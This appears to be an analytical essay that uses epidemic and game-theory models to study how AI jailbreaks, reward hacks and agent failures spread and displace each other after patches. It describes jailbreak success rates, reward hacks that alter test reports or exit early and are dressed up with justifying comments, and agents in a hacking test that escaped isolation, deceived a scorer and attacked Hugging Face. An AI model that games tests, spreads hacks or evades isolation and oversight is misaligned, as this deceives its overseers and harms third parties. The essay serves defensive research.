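Suppose the blocked jailbreak has a tax of 5% and the survivor has the average tax for its model. On Haiku 4.5, the survivor's relative disadvantage is about 0.30. With the 90% effective patch from the earlier example and no cross-protection, the survivor takes over when a third of use is on patched models. On Opus 4.6, the disadvantage is under 0.03 and the threshold is about 3%. If the blocked jailbreak had the higher tax, users would have had reason to prefer the survivor even before the patch.

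Evading a stronger defence does not always reduce answer quality either. Zhu and colleagues tested jailbreaks against the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block harmful exchanges. Some complex codes evaded them in 52% to 92% of attempts but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking evaded them in 92% to 100% of attempts and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Its more evasive versions reduced accuracy no more than its less evasive ones. In biological terms, this attack would be a resistant strain that loses almost no fitness.

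Jailbreaks can have drawbacks other than worse answers. Running an automated attack takes skill and money, which may put it out of reach for most people who copy jailbreaks from a forum. But it is mainly the person who finds the jailbreak who needs that skill and money, and they can share the result with many others. Nobody has measured how much answer quality or the difficulty of running an attack affects which jailbreaks people share.

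### Protection against other jailbreaks

The patch's effect on the surviving family, $x$ in the formula, may matter as much as the survivor's disadvantage. One estimate comes from the data of Piet and colleagues, who trained a detector on the first month of jailbreaks and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The low miss rate suggests strong cross-protection, but the later samples included some of the old prompts, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector, whereas a real patch gives them a reason to adapt.

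Retraining the detector each week on its own labels cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, with the detector set to flag only 0.1% of harmless prompts. This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. The researchers expect the method to fail against a completely new technique.

Another approach is to train the model to ignore jailbreak text around a harmful request. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each request in its plain form, which usually produced a refusal, then trained it to give the same answer when jailbreak text was added. A second version trained the model to keep its internal activity similar in the two cases. Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash harder to jailbreak, and training on the answers worked better.

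Consistency training could protect against many families of jailbreaks, because it teaches the model to disregard the added text rather than recognise one particular trick. The second version showed modest evidence of this. It trained only on the part of the prompt after the added text, which should have made it weaker against jailbreaks that put text at the end, but it reduced those too. The method can't help where a model would answer the plain request anyway, since there is no refusal to extend to the version with added text. A strict test of protection across families would leave entire families out of the training and compare how often they succeed before and after it.

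The reason some jailbreaks work on several models may also indicate how broadly a repair could work. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests in 20 models with downloadable weights. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether harmless prompts that produced similar internal activity in one model also did so in the other. Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another if the two were similar, and no highly similar pair had weak transfer. When they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, jailbreaks transferred better between the two, so similarity appears to be a cause of transfer.

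Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent prompts, as well as gaps in safety training. If several families exploit the same flaw, one repair might block them all, leaving few survivors to spread. They tested attacks rather than repairs, so this remains a possibility. Their results more clearly imply that a jailbreak blocked on one model will often still work on similar models without the patch.

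Displacement is harder to detect when a provider releases a new model, because the jailbreak that works best often differs between models from separate pretraining runs, as Chang and colleagues found with small models. A different jailbreak could therefore become the most popular after a release even if nobody had patched the old one. The ranking of jailbreaks usually changes more than their strength does. The most effective 10% of prompts on one model still worked 93% as often on a model from another pretraining run with the same data.

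### Success over all variants

Researchers often report the success rate of an attack's best version. A patch that blocks this version may leave most of the vulnerability in place, because other versions can succeed on the same harmful requests and on some that the best version misses. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, therefore propose reporting union coverage, the share of harmful requests on which at least one version of an attack succeeds.

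They tested two attacks on 100 harmful requests. One uses a second model to keep rewriting the request, and the other puts the request in code. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the minimum number of requests that would still succeed if the best version stopped working and the others did not.

| Attack and target | Versions | Best version | All versions together | Still open without the best |
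|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 3 | 69% | 88% | at least 55% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 75% | 93% | at least 64% |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 100% | at least 80% |
| Code, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 85% | at least 33% |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 43% | at least 26% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version worked on 17 of the 100 requests. All 36 versions together worked on 43, so at least 26 requests would remain vulnerable after a patch that blocked the best one. That is more than the best version's 17, even though none of the remaining versions would have become more effective. This is persistence, and it becomes displacement only if people use the remaining versions more because the best one no longer works. Union coverage indicates how much they could achieve by doing so.

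Maple and colleagues say that different versions succeed on different requests, but their figures don't fully establish this. They compare the combined successes of all versions, with one attempt each, to the best version's single attempt. On Mistral-7B, the three rewriting versions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 88%. If their successes had been independent, that combined figure would have been about 93%, so they overlapped somewhat more than chance would predict. Giving the best version as many attempts as all the versions combined would show how much their variety adds.

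The same caution applies to low success rates in public tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026 tests on chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 51% for the first model and 95% for the second. The true figures are probably lower, because a request that resists one jailbreak is likely to resist similar ones. Still, a determined attacker's chance of success depends on all the available jailbreaks, including those that a patch doesn't block.

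### Side effects of patches

Broader patches could leave fewer surviving jailbreaks, but they may also block harmless requests. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 cases in which one of eight models had given real help with a harmful request. For each case, they wrote a local test of 30 prompts. The original prompt and 19 variants, such as paraphrases and translations, are harmful. The other ten are harmless but share the original's structure or alarming words.

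A good patch should make the model refuse all twenty harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful prompts and zero on the rest. Canesse and colleagues tested four methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it responds, without retraining it. Methods that strongly suppressed the harmful prompts could also make the model refuse many similar harmless ones. Even then, scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, sometimes hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these unnecessary refusals.

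The harmful variants in this test are close relatives of the original, so a high score on them is not evidence of protection against an unrelated family of jailbreaks. Refusals of harmless requests might even help such a family spread. People whose legitimate questions are refused have a reason to look for a jailbreak, and they will find the ones the patch missed. The surviving family would then grow because the patch created new demand for jailbreaks, not because it removed a competing one. To tell which had happened, a provider would need to check whether the family's new users had previously used the blocked jailbreak or none at all.

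## What happens when a failure spreads from agent to agent?

Jailbreaks spread when people pass them on. AI agents that read one another's messages, code or files can also spread a failure without human help, because one agent's output becomes part of another's input. Researchers can measure how often a failure passes between agents and use the results in epidemic equations.

### The infection equation

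*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a language model that also reads images. One agent started with a harmful image in its memory. In each round, the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair asked the other a question about an image from its own memory. If the image was the harmful one, the answering agent could store it too and later pass it on.

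Let $c$ be the share of agents that are infected, $\beta$ the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean partner, and $\gamma$ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. A pair consists of an infected questioner and a clean partner with probability $c(1-c)$, and there are half as many pairs as agents, so

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta\,c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c.$$

The infection dies out if $\beta \le 2\gamma$. Otherwise the infected share of agents settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$, however few had it at first. An infection lasts $1/\gamma$ rounds on average, and an agent asks the question in only half of its rounds, so $R_0 = \beta/(2\gamma)$. With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, $R_0$ is 4 and 75% of agents end up infected.

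In the million-agent simulations, nearly every agent was infected within 27 to 31 rounds. A larger population would not take much longer to infect. If every exposure caused infection and no agent recovered, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

*AgentWorm* (2026) applies a similar model to an assumed population of 40,000 agents running on OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework. Each agent contacts five others per cycle, and 5% of infected agents recover per cycle. An infected agent infects between 2.0 and 4.2 others per cycle, depending on the language model. The paper calls these figures $R_0$, but they cover only one cycle. Over the whole infection, which lasts many cycles, the reproduction number is 21 to 32. Even at the lower end, about 95% of agents would be infected, and stopping the spread would require two thirds of infected agents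 to recover in every cycle. These are projections, and no such outbreak has occurred.

A failure can spread between agents that have no direct contact. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), personal assistants only read and wrote files that their users exchanged. In the larger simulations, an attack still reached 60% to 80% of assistants built on GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight.

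The equations don't describe every kind of spread well. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted two standard epidemic models to the spread of alarm among simulated agents in an evacuation. Neither model could reproduce both phases of the curve with one transmission rate and one recovery rate. Gu and colleagues' equation fit their simulations, but their agents met in exactly the way the equation assumes.

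### Spreading a cure or removing the infection

Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that brings $\beta$ down to $2\gamma$. *Cowpox* (2025) proposed that the defender release what is in effect a competing strain, a "cure" image that agents pass on instead of the harmful one.

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* that a cure that spreads among agents suppresses the symptoms of infection without returning the agents to normal. In their model, agents are clean, infected or cured. If the cure converts infected agents more readily than the infection takes over clean or cured ones, the cure eventually spreads to the whole population. The agents then keep retrieving the same image, and their conversations become less varied.

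Ma and colleagues' own defence keeps the threshold but raises the recovery rate. Each agent privately simulates conversations between several personas. If the conversations keep returning to the same image and producing similar answers, the agent treats itself as infected and deletes the suspect images from its memory. In a test with 128 agents, four of them infected at the start, at most seven (5.47%) were ever infected over 64 rounds, compared with more than 95% without a defence. With the spreading cure, the share ever infected often still approached 100%, probably because the cure reached many agents after the infection did.

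### Two variants with different recovery rates

Gu and colleagues' equation extends easily to two variants, A and B. If an agent can carry only one at a time, they compete for clean agents:

$$\frac{dc_A}{dt} = c_A\left[\frac{\beta_A}{2}(1-c_A-c_B) - \gamma_A\right], \qquad \frac{dc_B}{dt} = c_B\left[\frac{\beta_B}{2}(1-c_A-c_B) - \gamma_B\right].$$

To find the winner, divide each variant's proportional growth rate by its infection rate and subtract one from the other. The share of clean agents cancels out, which leaves

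$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{\ln c_A}{\beta_A} - \frac{\ln c_B}{\beta_B}\right) = \frac{\gamma_B}{\beta_B} - \frac{\gamma_A}{\beta_A}.$$

The right side is constant, so the variant with the lower ratio of recovery to infection, and therefore the higher $R_0$, displaces the other. If both are equally infectious, the variant from which agents recover more slowly displaces the other.

Suppose both variants have an infection rate of 0.8, and agents recover from B slightly faster than from A. The table shows where the population settles under different treatments.

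| Treatment | Recovery from A | Recovery from B | Agents with A | Agents with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.12 | 75% | 0% |
| Doubles recovery from A only | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0% | 70% |
| Doubles recovery from both | 0.20 | 0.24 | 50% | 0% |
| Quadruples recovery from both | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0% | 0% |

Treating only A lets B replace it, an effect called competitive release, and total infection falls only from 75% to 70%. Without B, the same treatment would have reduced infection to 50%. If the variants did not compete, B would infect 70% of agents both before and after treatment.

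### Reward hacks copied between coding agents

The failures in these simulations start with an attacker, while those in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* start with training. Hu and colleagues, at Meta and Duke University, trained small open-weight models on documents about ways to fool a test program, then used reinforcement learning on hard programming problems with a scorer that could be fooled in those ways. The models learned to hack, and the experiments on spread used two of them as sources of hacking. One, a Qwen model, mostly altered the test report, and the other, a Gemma model, mostly ended the program early.

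The researchers then gave other agents a new problem each and showed them three, five or ten of a source's passing solutions, presented as a team's earlier work on other problems. They counted a solution as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed scorer and failed a stricter one. The table shows the share of submissions that were hacks when agents saw ten examples.

| Target model | Altered test report | Early exit |
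|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that altering reports spread more easily than exiting early because the file that alters the reports looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, while an early exit has no obvious connection with solving the problem. The two hacks came from different source models, so other differences in the code may also have contributed.

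A model with a low rate in this table can still be vulnerable under other conditions. Llama 3.3 70B copied no altered reports from examples, but it hacked 40.9% of problems when the Qwen source wrote the plans and revised them after each failure. GPT-5.5 also hacked more when it could retry. After seeing ten examples from the Qwen source, it went on to submit at least one hack in about 25% of the cases where its first attempt failed. These figures count any hack over several attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. But they show that a defence tested only on copied code could miss hacks that spread through plans or repeated attempts.

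### The propagation factor

To work out whether a rare hack will spread, Hu and colleagues consider a chain in which each agent sees $k$ passing solutions from the agent before it. Let $x$ be the small share of those solutions that are hacks. The chance that the next agent sees exactly one hack is about $kx$. If $\theta_1$ is the chance that it then produces a hack itself, it does so in about $kx\theta_1$ of its attempts. Let $u_0$ be the share of attempts that pass when an agent has seen no hacks. The share of hacks among the next agent's passing solutions is then about $\mathcal{R}x$, where

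$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

This propagation factor works like $R_0$. A rare hack becomes more common along the chain if the factor is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. Suppose agents see five solutions and pass 40% of the time without hacking. If they adopt the hack 6% of the time, the factor is $5 \times 0.06/0.4 = 0.75$, and a hack that starts in 1% of passing solutions would fall to about 0.24% after five steps. If they adopt it 10% of the time, the factor is $5 \times 0.10/0.4 = 1.25$, and the hack would rise to about 3% over the same five steps.

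The honest success rate is in the denominator because honest solutions dilute the hacks. With 10% adoption, raising that rate from 40% to 60% would lower the factor from 1.25 to 0.83. Strictly, $u_0$ includes any pass that doesn't use one of the hacks under study, so it can include other kinds of cheating. A factor below 1 doesn't guarantee protection against hacks that are already common, since several hacked examples may be more persuasive than one.

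Hu and colleagues tested dilution in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on problems that the model usually failed. They added honest solutions to the pool from which the agents' examples came. The formula predicted that hacks would stop spreading once these added solutions made up about 53% of the pool. Hacks became more common when no honest solutions were added, persisted when the added share was 36%, and declined when it was 53% or 69%.

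Honest solutions also helped when one agent combined the work of several others. Claude Opus 4.7 kept an early-exit hack in 42.7% of cases where only the hacking agent's solution had passed, but in none of the cases where another agent's solution had also passed. Assigning work by past success instead helps hacks spread. Several models that managed a team gave more tasks to a hacking agent than to an honest version of the same agent, which would expose the rest of the team to more of the hacking agent's code.

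### A hack that became easier to copy

At first, early exits spread less readily than altered reports, but agents changed them as they copied them. The Gemma source usually submitted little more than the exit. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard problems, later agents placed the exit inside otherwise normal code and added comments to justify it. According to a Claude model that graded these comments, justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain. The share of hacks rose sharply between the second and third agents and stayed high.

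Hu and colleagues then used the sixth agent in the chain as a new source. With ten examples, adoption of the early exit rose from 14.7% to 83.2% in Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 15.6% to 87.1% in Qwen3-235B, and from 18.6% to 43.8% in Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 still adopted it only 1.4% of the time.

Some of this increase may have come from the rest of the code, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is a stronger programmer than the original source. The estimated propagation factors are better evidence for the role of the comments. On hard problems, the factor was 3.40 for hacks with a justification (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) and below 1 for hacks without one. On the full set of problems, where honest solutions were more common, the factor was below 1 for both kinds. A hack that spreads poorly when a developer first finds it may therefore spread well later.

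### Review as treatment

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review in teams where the Qwen source did the planning. In self-review, the agent that wrote the code checked whether it really solved the problem and could rewrite it. This reduced hacking in every model tested, but most models still produced some hacks. In the other kind, a separate verifier accepted or rejected each solution, which blocked most hacks. When the team received the verifier's objections, several verifiers cut delivered hacks to zero or nearly zero. But even these verifiers rejected some genuine solutions, and most verifiers let more hacks through when told the code had passed its tests.

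A verifier can stop a hack from spreading without catching every copy. If it accepts a share $a_H$ of hacks and a share $a_N$ of other passing solutions, the propagation factor becomes $\mathcal{R}\,a_H/a_N$. Growth turns into decay when

$$\frac{a_H}{a_N} < \frac{1}{\mathcal{R}}.$$

The justified early exit has a factor of 3.40, so a verifier that accepts 90% of other passing solutions must accept fewer than about 26% of hacks. If it accepts only half of the other solutions, it must accept fewer than 15% of hacks, because fewer honest solutions remain to dilute them.

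The condition applies to each hack separately. Suppose hacks A and B both have a factor of 2, and a verifier accepts 90% of other solutions, 10% of A and 80% of B. A's factor falls to 0.22, so A disappears, but B's falls only to 1.78, so B keeps spreading. Whether removing A also helps B depends on how common A was. If both hacks are rare, neither changes the pool of examples much, so removing A has little effect on B's spread.

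If A is common, it can limit B's spread by filling the pool of examples that agents see. Suppose agents see five examples, adopt B 10% of the time after seeing it once, and pass 40% of the time without A. B's factor is then $5 \times 0.10/0.4 = 1.25$. If widespread use of A raises the pass rate to 80%, B's factor falls to $5 \times 0.10/0.8 = 0.63$, and B dies out. A verifier that removes only A would bring B's factor back to 1.25 and let B spread. This assumes that seeing A doesn't affect how readily agents adopt B. If examples of A make cheating in general seem acceptable, removing A could also make B rarer.

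In Hu and colleagues' experiments, verifiers checked whether a solution was legitimate, whatever trick it used. The results show that hacks spread and that review can stop them. The experiments did not test whether a review that catches only one of two competing hacks causes the other to replace it.

### Agent networks in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 then attacked the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

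The conditions favoured the spread of a hack. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets could not be broken in the intended way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The agents' honest success rate was close to zero, so they had few honest solutions to share.

The agents also switched between strategies. Within hours they found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers, and most of the work on the board over the next day or so went into deceiving the scorer or falsifying records. When one agent found a promising way into Hugging Face's systems and another reproduced it, hundreds of agents left other projects to pursue it.

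This is the closest documented case to displacement between agents. Expecting a check on one form of cheating seems to have pushed the agents towards other forms. Agents that expected no check would have had little reason to keep looking for other ways to cheat, but the study had no such group for comparison. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and warn that these agents made errors.

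Testing agents one at a time would probably not have predicted how many would join. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguish between starting an unsafe strategy and adopting one already under way. In their tests of four AI systems on 20 scenarios, agents took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% when they inherited a record of harmful work in progress. The researchers wrote these records into the agents' histories, so the experiment measures susceptibility and doesn't show a failure spreading unaided.

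Another group of OpenAI agents shared cheating methods on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers who discovered this, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), said activity plummeted a day after OpenAI found out. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more sites where agents had gathered.

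If agents moved to those sites because they had lost the wiki, this would be displacement. But they may have been using the other sites all along, in which case the discoveries are closer to the unmasking of pneumococcal serotypes. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used several channels at once, although one carried most of their messages. The dates of posts would help distinguish the two explanations, since displacement would cause activity on other sites to rise just after activity on the wiki fell.

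## Which assumptions of the epidemic models fail for AI?

The two-strain models rest on seven assumptions that are roughly true of bacteria. How well the assumptions hold for AI depends on whether the variants are behaviours that an AI model learns in training, jailbreaks that users share, or strategies that agents copy.

| Assumption | Behaviours in training | Jailbreaks among users | Strategies among agents |
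|---|---|---|---|
| Variants compete for one limited resource | True if one hack earns full reward | True only of users' attention | True if agents copy from a shared pool |
| Variants copy themselves with inheritance | False, but reinforcement has a similar effect | True | True, but copies change quickly |
| New variants arise blindly | Partly true | False | False if agents reason about checks |
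| Treatment acts host by host | False | False for hosted models, true for downloaded ones | Partly true |
| Treatment affects only its target | Often false | Often false | Little evidence |
| Resistance has a cost | Depends on the rewards | True, but the cost can be tiny | Sometimes true |
| Conditions last until equilibrium | Depends on the length of training | Rarely true | True if the strategy spreads fast |

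### Competition for one resource

Bacterial strains compete for space within a person and for people to colonise (Knight, Davies and colleagues, 2019, *Mathematical modelling for antibiotic resistance control policy*). But a model that is open to ten jailbreaks is no less open to an eleventh, so jailbreaks can compete only for users' attention. In training, reward hacks compete when any one of them earns the full reward, but habits that each add to the reward do not.

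Weaker competition makes exclusion less likely. In a model of cancer treatment, Stein, Salvioli and colleagues (2023), in *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory*, use a coefficient $\alpha$ for how strongly one type of cell holds back another. We can add such a coefficient to the drug model. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the shares of hosts with each variant, and both variants persist, the shares settle at

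$$x_A = 1-\frac{1}{R_A}-\alpha x_B, \qquad x_B = 1-\frac{1}{R_B}-\alpha x_A.$$

The table uses reproduction numbers of 2.5 for A and 2.25 for B.

| Strength of competition ($\alpha$) | Hosts with B while A is present | Hosts with B after A is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 56% |
| 0 | 56% | 56% |

A excludes B only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.93. Below that, both persist, and the weaker the competition, the less B gains from A's removal. Values of $\alpha$ below 1 are plausible for jailbreaks, because someone who already uses A gains nothing from hearing about it again but may still learn B.

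### Copying and inheritance

Bacteria usually pass resistance on unchanged. *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* (Blanquart, 2019) describes 17 samples of *S. aureus* that had gained resistance only twice in about 35 years of evolution from a common ancestor. A modeller can therefore treat susceptible and resistant strains as fixed types.

People and agents often edit AI failures as they copy them. One jailbreak in Piet and colleagues' collection is named "Dev Mode v2", which suggests that someone revised an earlier prompt. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the early-exit hack became several times easier to copy after passing through only six agents. When variants change this fast, a reproduction number measured at the start may not predict which one becomes most common.

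Extinction is also less final for a jailbreak than for a bacterial strain. A jailbreak that nobody uses can remain on a website, and someone can try it on the next model. In the coexistence models, the website would correspond to an outside source that can keep reintroducing the losing variant.

Behaviours inside a model don't copy themselves. The replicator equation can still describe reward hacks, because the more often a model uses a hack, the more often training strengthens it. But the equation assumes that one behaviour affects another only by replacing it in some of the model's attempts. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, however, penalising one hack made a different one rarer on other problems. The analogy is even weaker for learned shortcuts, because a classifier can rely on several for the same image.

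### Blind variation and deliberate search

Mutations arise regardless of which drug a patient will take, and treatment then selects among them. By contrast, people who look for jailbreaks know what they want and learn from each refusal. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of AI security, reports that simple attacks that adapt to the target almost always succeed against many safety-trained models. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* also says that attacks grow more sophisticated when defences improve.

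*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) builds this pressure into a training method. An attacking model hides a security weakness in a working code change, and reviewing models try to find it. The attacker earns more the worse the reviewers do, so once they learn to recognise one form of concealment, it can earn more by trying another. But with a single attacker and a single reviewer, training collapsed onto one strategy and both stopped improving, much as one strain excludes the rest. The researchers avoided this by training several attackers and reviewers, regularly replacing the weakest, and giving extra reward to models that differed from their peers.

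In an epidemic model, variant B can replace A only if some hosts already carry B or a mutation happens to produce it. With AI, a patch that blocks A can lead attackers to search for B deliberately, so how fast B appears depends on how hard it is to find.

Reward hacks fall between random variation and deliberate search, because a model's attempts vary partly at random and training can strengthen only what the model tries. Agents can search more deliberately. In the Hugging Face incident, agents changed their methods because they expected a check that did not exist.

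### Treatment of every copy at once

In the drug model, untreated hosts help the susceptible strain survive. An AI provider can update every hosted copy of a model at once, which raises coverage on that service from zero to 100%. A repaired scorer likewise applies to every later attempt in a training run. Either change leaves no untreated hosts in that service or run, so any coexistence of susceptible and resistant variants that depended on them ends.

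Downloaded models are an exception. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that their developers cannot recall copies already in circulation or guarantee that users will install an update. Users can also easily disable external safeguards such as content filters, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A jailbreak blocked on hosted models can therefore persist on old downloaded copies while another spreads on the hosted models, much like two strains in groups with different treatment rates. The old copies remain attractive because open models trail closed ones by only four to eight months, according to estimates cited by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute.

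The files that agents share may be a refuge for hacks. A model update reaches every agent that runs on the hosted model, but it doesn't remove hacked code from those files. Updated agents could learn the hack again from that code.

### Effects on other variants

The drug models assume that treatment does not affect the resistant strain, but AI defences often reduce or increase failures they do not target. Pahwa and colleagues also used their method to train a guard, a model that screens for harmful requests, against adapting attackers. On requests left out of its training, the guard reduced attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%. WildGuard, a guard trained on a fixed collection of examples, reduced it to 8.9%. Protection this broad can suppress both the original failure and the one that would have replaced it.

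Hardening a model against one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attack succeeded 39.2% of the time against a model hardened against a different attack, but only 11.5% of the time against the model that the hardened one was built from. An untargeted failure could therefore become more common without any competition between variants.

Such damage makes the cross-protection $x$ negative in the threshold for jailbreaks. In the earlier example, the patch was 90% effective and the surviving jailbreak was 10% less useful. If the patch also increased the surviving jailbreak's success by half, the threshold would fall from 11% of use on patched models to about 7%.

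### The cost of resistance

Nearly all models of antibiotic resistance give resistant strains a fitness disadvantage because, as Blanquart explains, those strains would otherwise eventually take over. The results can be very sensitive to the size of this disadvantage. In a well-mixed population with European treatment rates, *Host population structure and treatment frequency maintain balancing selection on drug resistance* found that resistant and sensitive strains coexisted only when the disadvantage was 2% or less. Knight and colleagues note that such disadvantages are common but not universal, and that there is no overwhelming evidence that they are unavoidable.

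When resistance puts a strain at a disadvantage without treatment, it is also reversible, since the susceptible strain should recover once treatment stops. Gonorrhoea's resistance to the drug cefixime fell after prescribing changed in 2010, and *Estimating the fitness cost and benefit of cefixime resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae* attributes the fall to a substantial disadvantage of this kind. Mutations that compensate for the disadvantage could weaken the reversal, as they have in other bacteria.

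Some AI variants carry almost no penalty. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that add more text to a request tend to reduce accuracy more, but that capable models lose less overall. Two reward hacks that both earn full marks get the same reward, so the penalty $c$ is zero. The threshold $c/e$ is then also zero, and even slight coverage gives the surviving variant an advantage. Competition alone would not bring the old variant back after the patch was removed.

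Rarity is weaker evidence of a disadvantage in jailbreaks than in bacteria. A bacterial strain that has circulated for years and remained rare probably has some disadvantage, but a jailbreak may be rare because few people have discovered it yet.

### Time to reach equilibrium

Exclusion is the long-run outcome if conditions stay the same. Epidemic models of resistance often cover decades, but developers replace AI models within months. In the drug example with 50% coverage, the resistant strain doubles about every five weeks while rare. Starting from 1% of infections, it would reach only about a quarter of them in six months, and at 21% coverage it would hardly grow in that time.

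A new AI model may favour a different jailbreak from the previous one. Two families of jailbreaks could therefore coexist for years because neither has time to eliminate the other, even if one would eventually do so on any single model. Similarly, a penalty may look ineffective if training stops too soon. In one of Jiang and colleagues' runs, shortcuts disappeared only after more than 260 training steps.

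AI agents can reach equilibrium much faster than biological hosts. Gu and colleagues' simulated infection spread to nearly a million agents in about 30 rounds, which would take a few hours if each round lasted several minutes. For a fast-spreading strategy, the epidemic model's final state may therefore be a reasonable forecast.

### Games between attackers and defenders

Game theory is an alternative to epidemic models when people choose which variant to use. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a policy first, and the attacker observes it and responds. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes how such games guided police patrols at Los Angeles airport and the assignment of US air marshals to flights. In these games, each target is worth more to the attacker when the defender leaves it uncovered.

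Jailbreaks can play the role of targets. Suppose 60% of people want answers a model refuses to give, and jailbreak A is worth 10 to them and jailbreak B is worth 6. The provider can block A completely, or block 62.5% of attempts with A and 37.5% of attempts with B. Under the second policy, an attempt with either jailbreak is worth 3.75 on average, because 10 × 0.375 = 6 × 0.625 = 3.75.

For the epidemic version, suppose that each user of a jailbreak passes it on to a number of people equal to a quarter of the jailbreak's value. Before the patch, A then has an $R_0$ of 2.5 and B has an $R_0$ of 1.5.

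| Policy | Epidemic, a few people know B | Epidemic, nobody knows B | Game, B is free to find | Game, finding B costs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 60% use A | 60% use A | 60% use A | 60% use A |
| Block A completely | B slowly rises to 33% | Nobody uses either | 60% switch to B at once | Nobody uses either |
| Block some of both | Both die out | A dies out | 60% use A or B | 60% use A |

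When the provider blocks only A, the game predicts faster and larger displacement than the epidemic model, even if nobody used B before. If the provider instead splits its blocking between A and B, each jailbreak has an $R_0$ of 0.94 in the epidemic model and dies out. In the game, people keep trying because an occasional success is better than none, although the split policy reduces their gain from 6 to 3.75.

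In real use, a few people probably search deliberately and many more copy what they find. The game would describe how a replacement first appears, and the epidemic model would describe how widely it spreads.

The best policy may also depend on whether attackers can see what a provider has blocked. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that for a large class of these games, the defender's best policy against an attacker who observes it also works against one who doesn't. This result doesn't hold if an attacker can hit several targets at once, as someone with a list of jailbreaks can.

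Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2025), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity*, model whole populations of attackers and defenders who gradually adopt whatever pays best. If nobody punishes attackers, attacking a defended system pays when

$$b(1-v) > c_a,$$

where $b$ is the benefit of a successful attack, $v$ the chance that the defence works and $c_a$ the cost of an attempt. Even if a provider blocks 95% of attempts, a jailbreak worth 10 is still worth trying when an attempt costs less than 0.5. In 100,000 randomly generated games, the most common stable outcome was constant attack and defence, at 39.8%. This share depends on the ranges from which the researchers drew their numbers. When they added fines for attackers, the most common outcome became defence without attacks. Account bans might deter jailbreaking in a similar way, an effect that the two-strain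 models leave out.

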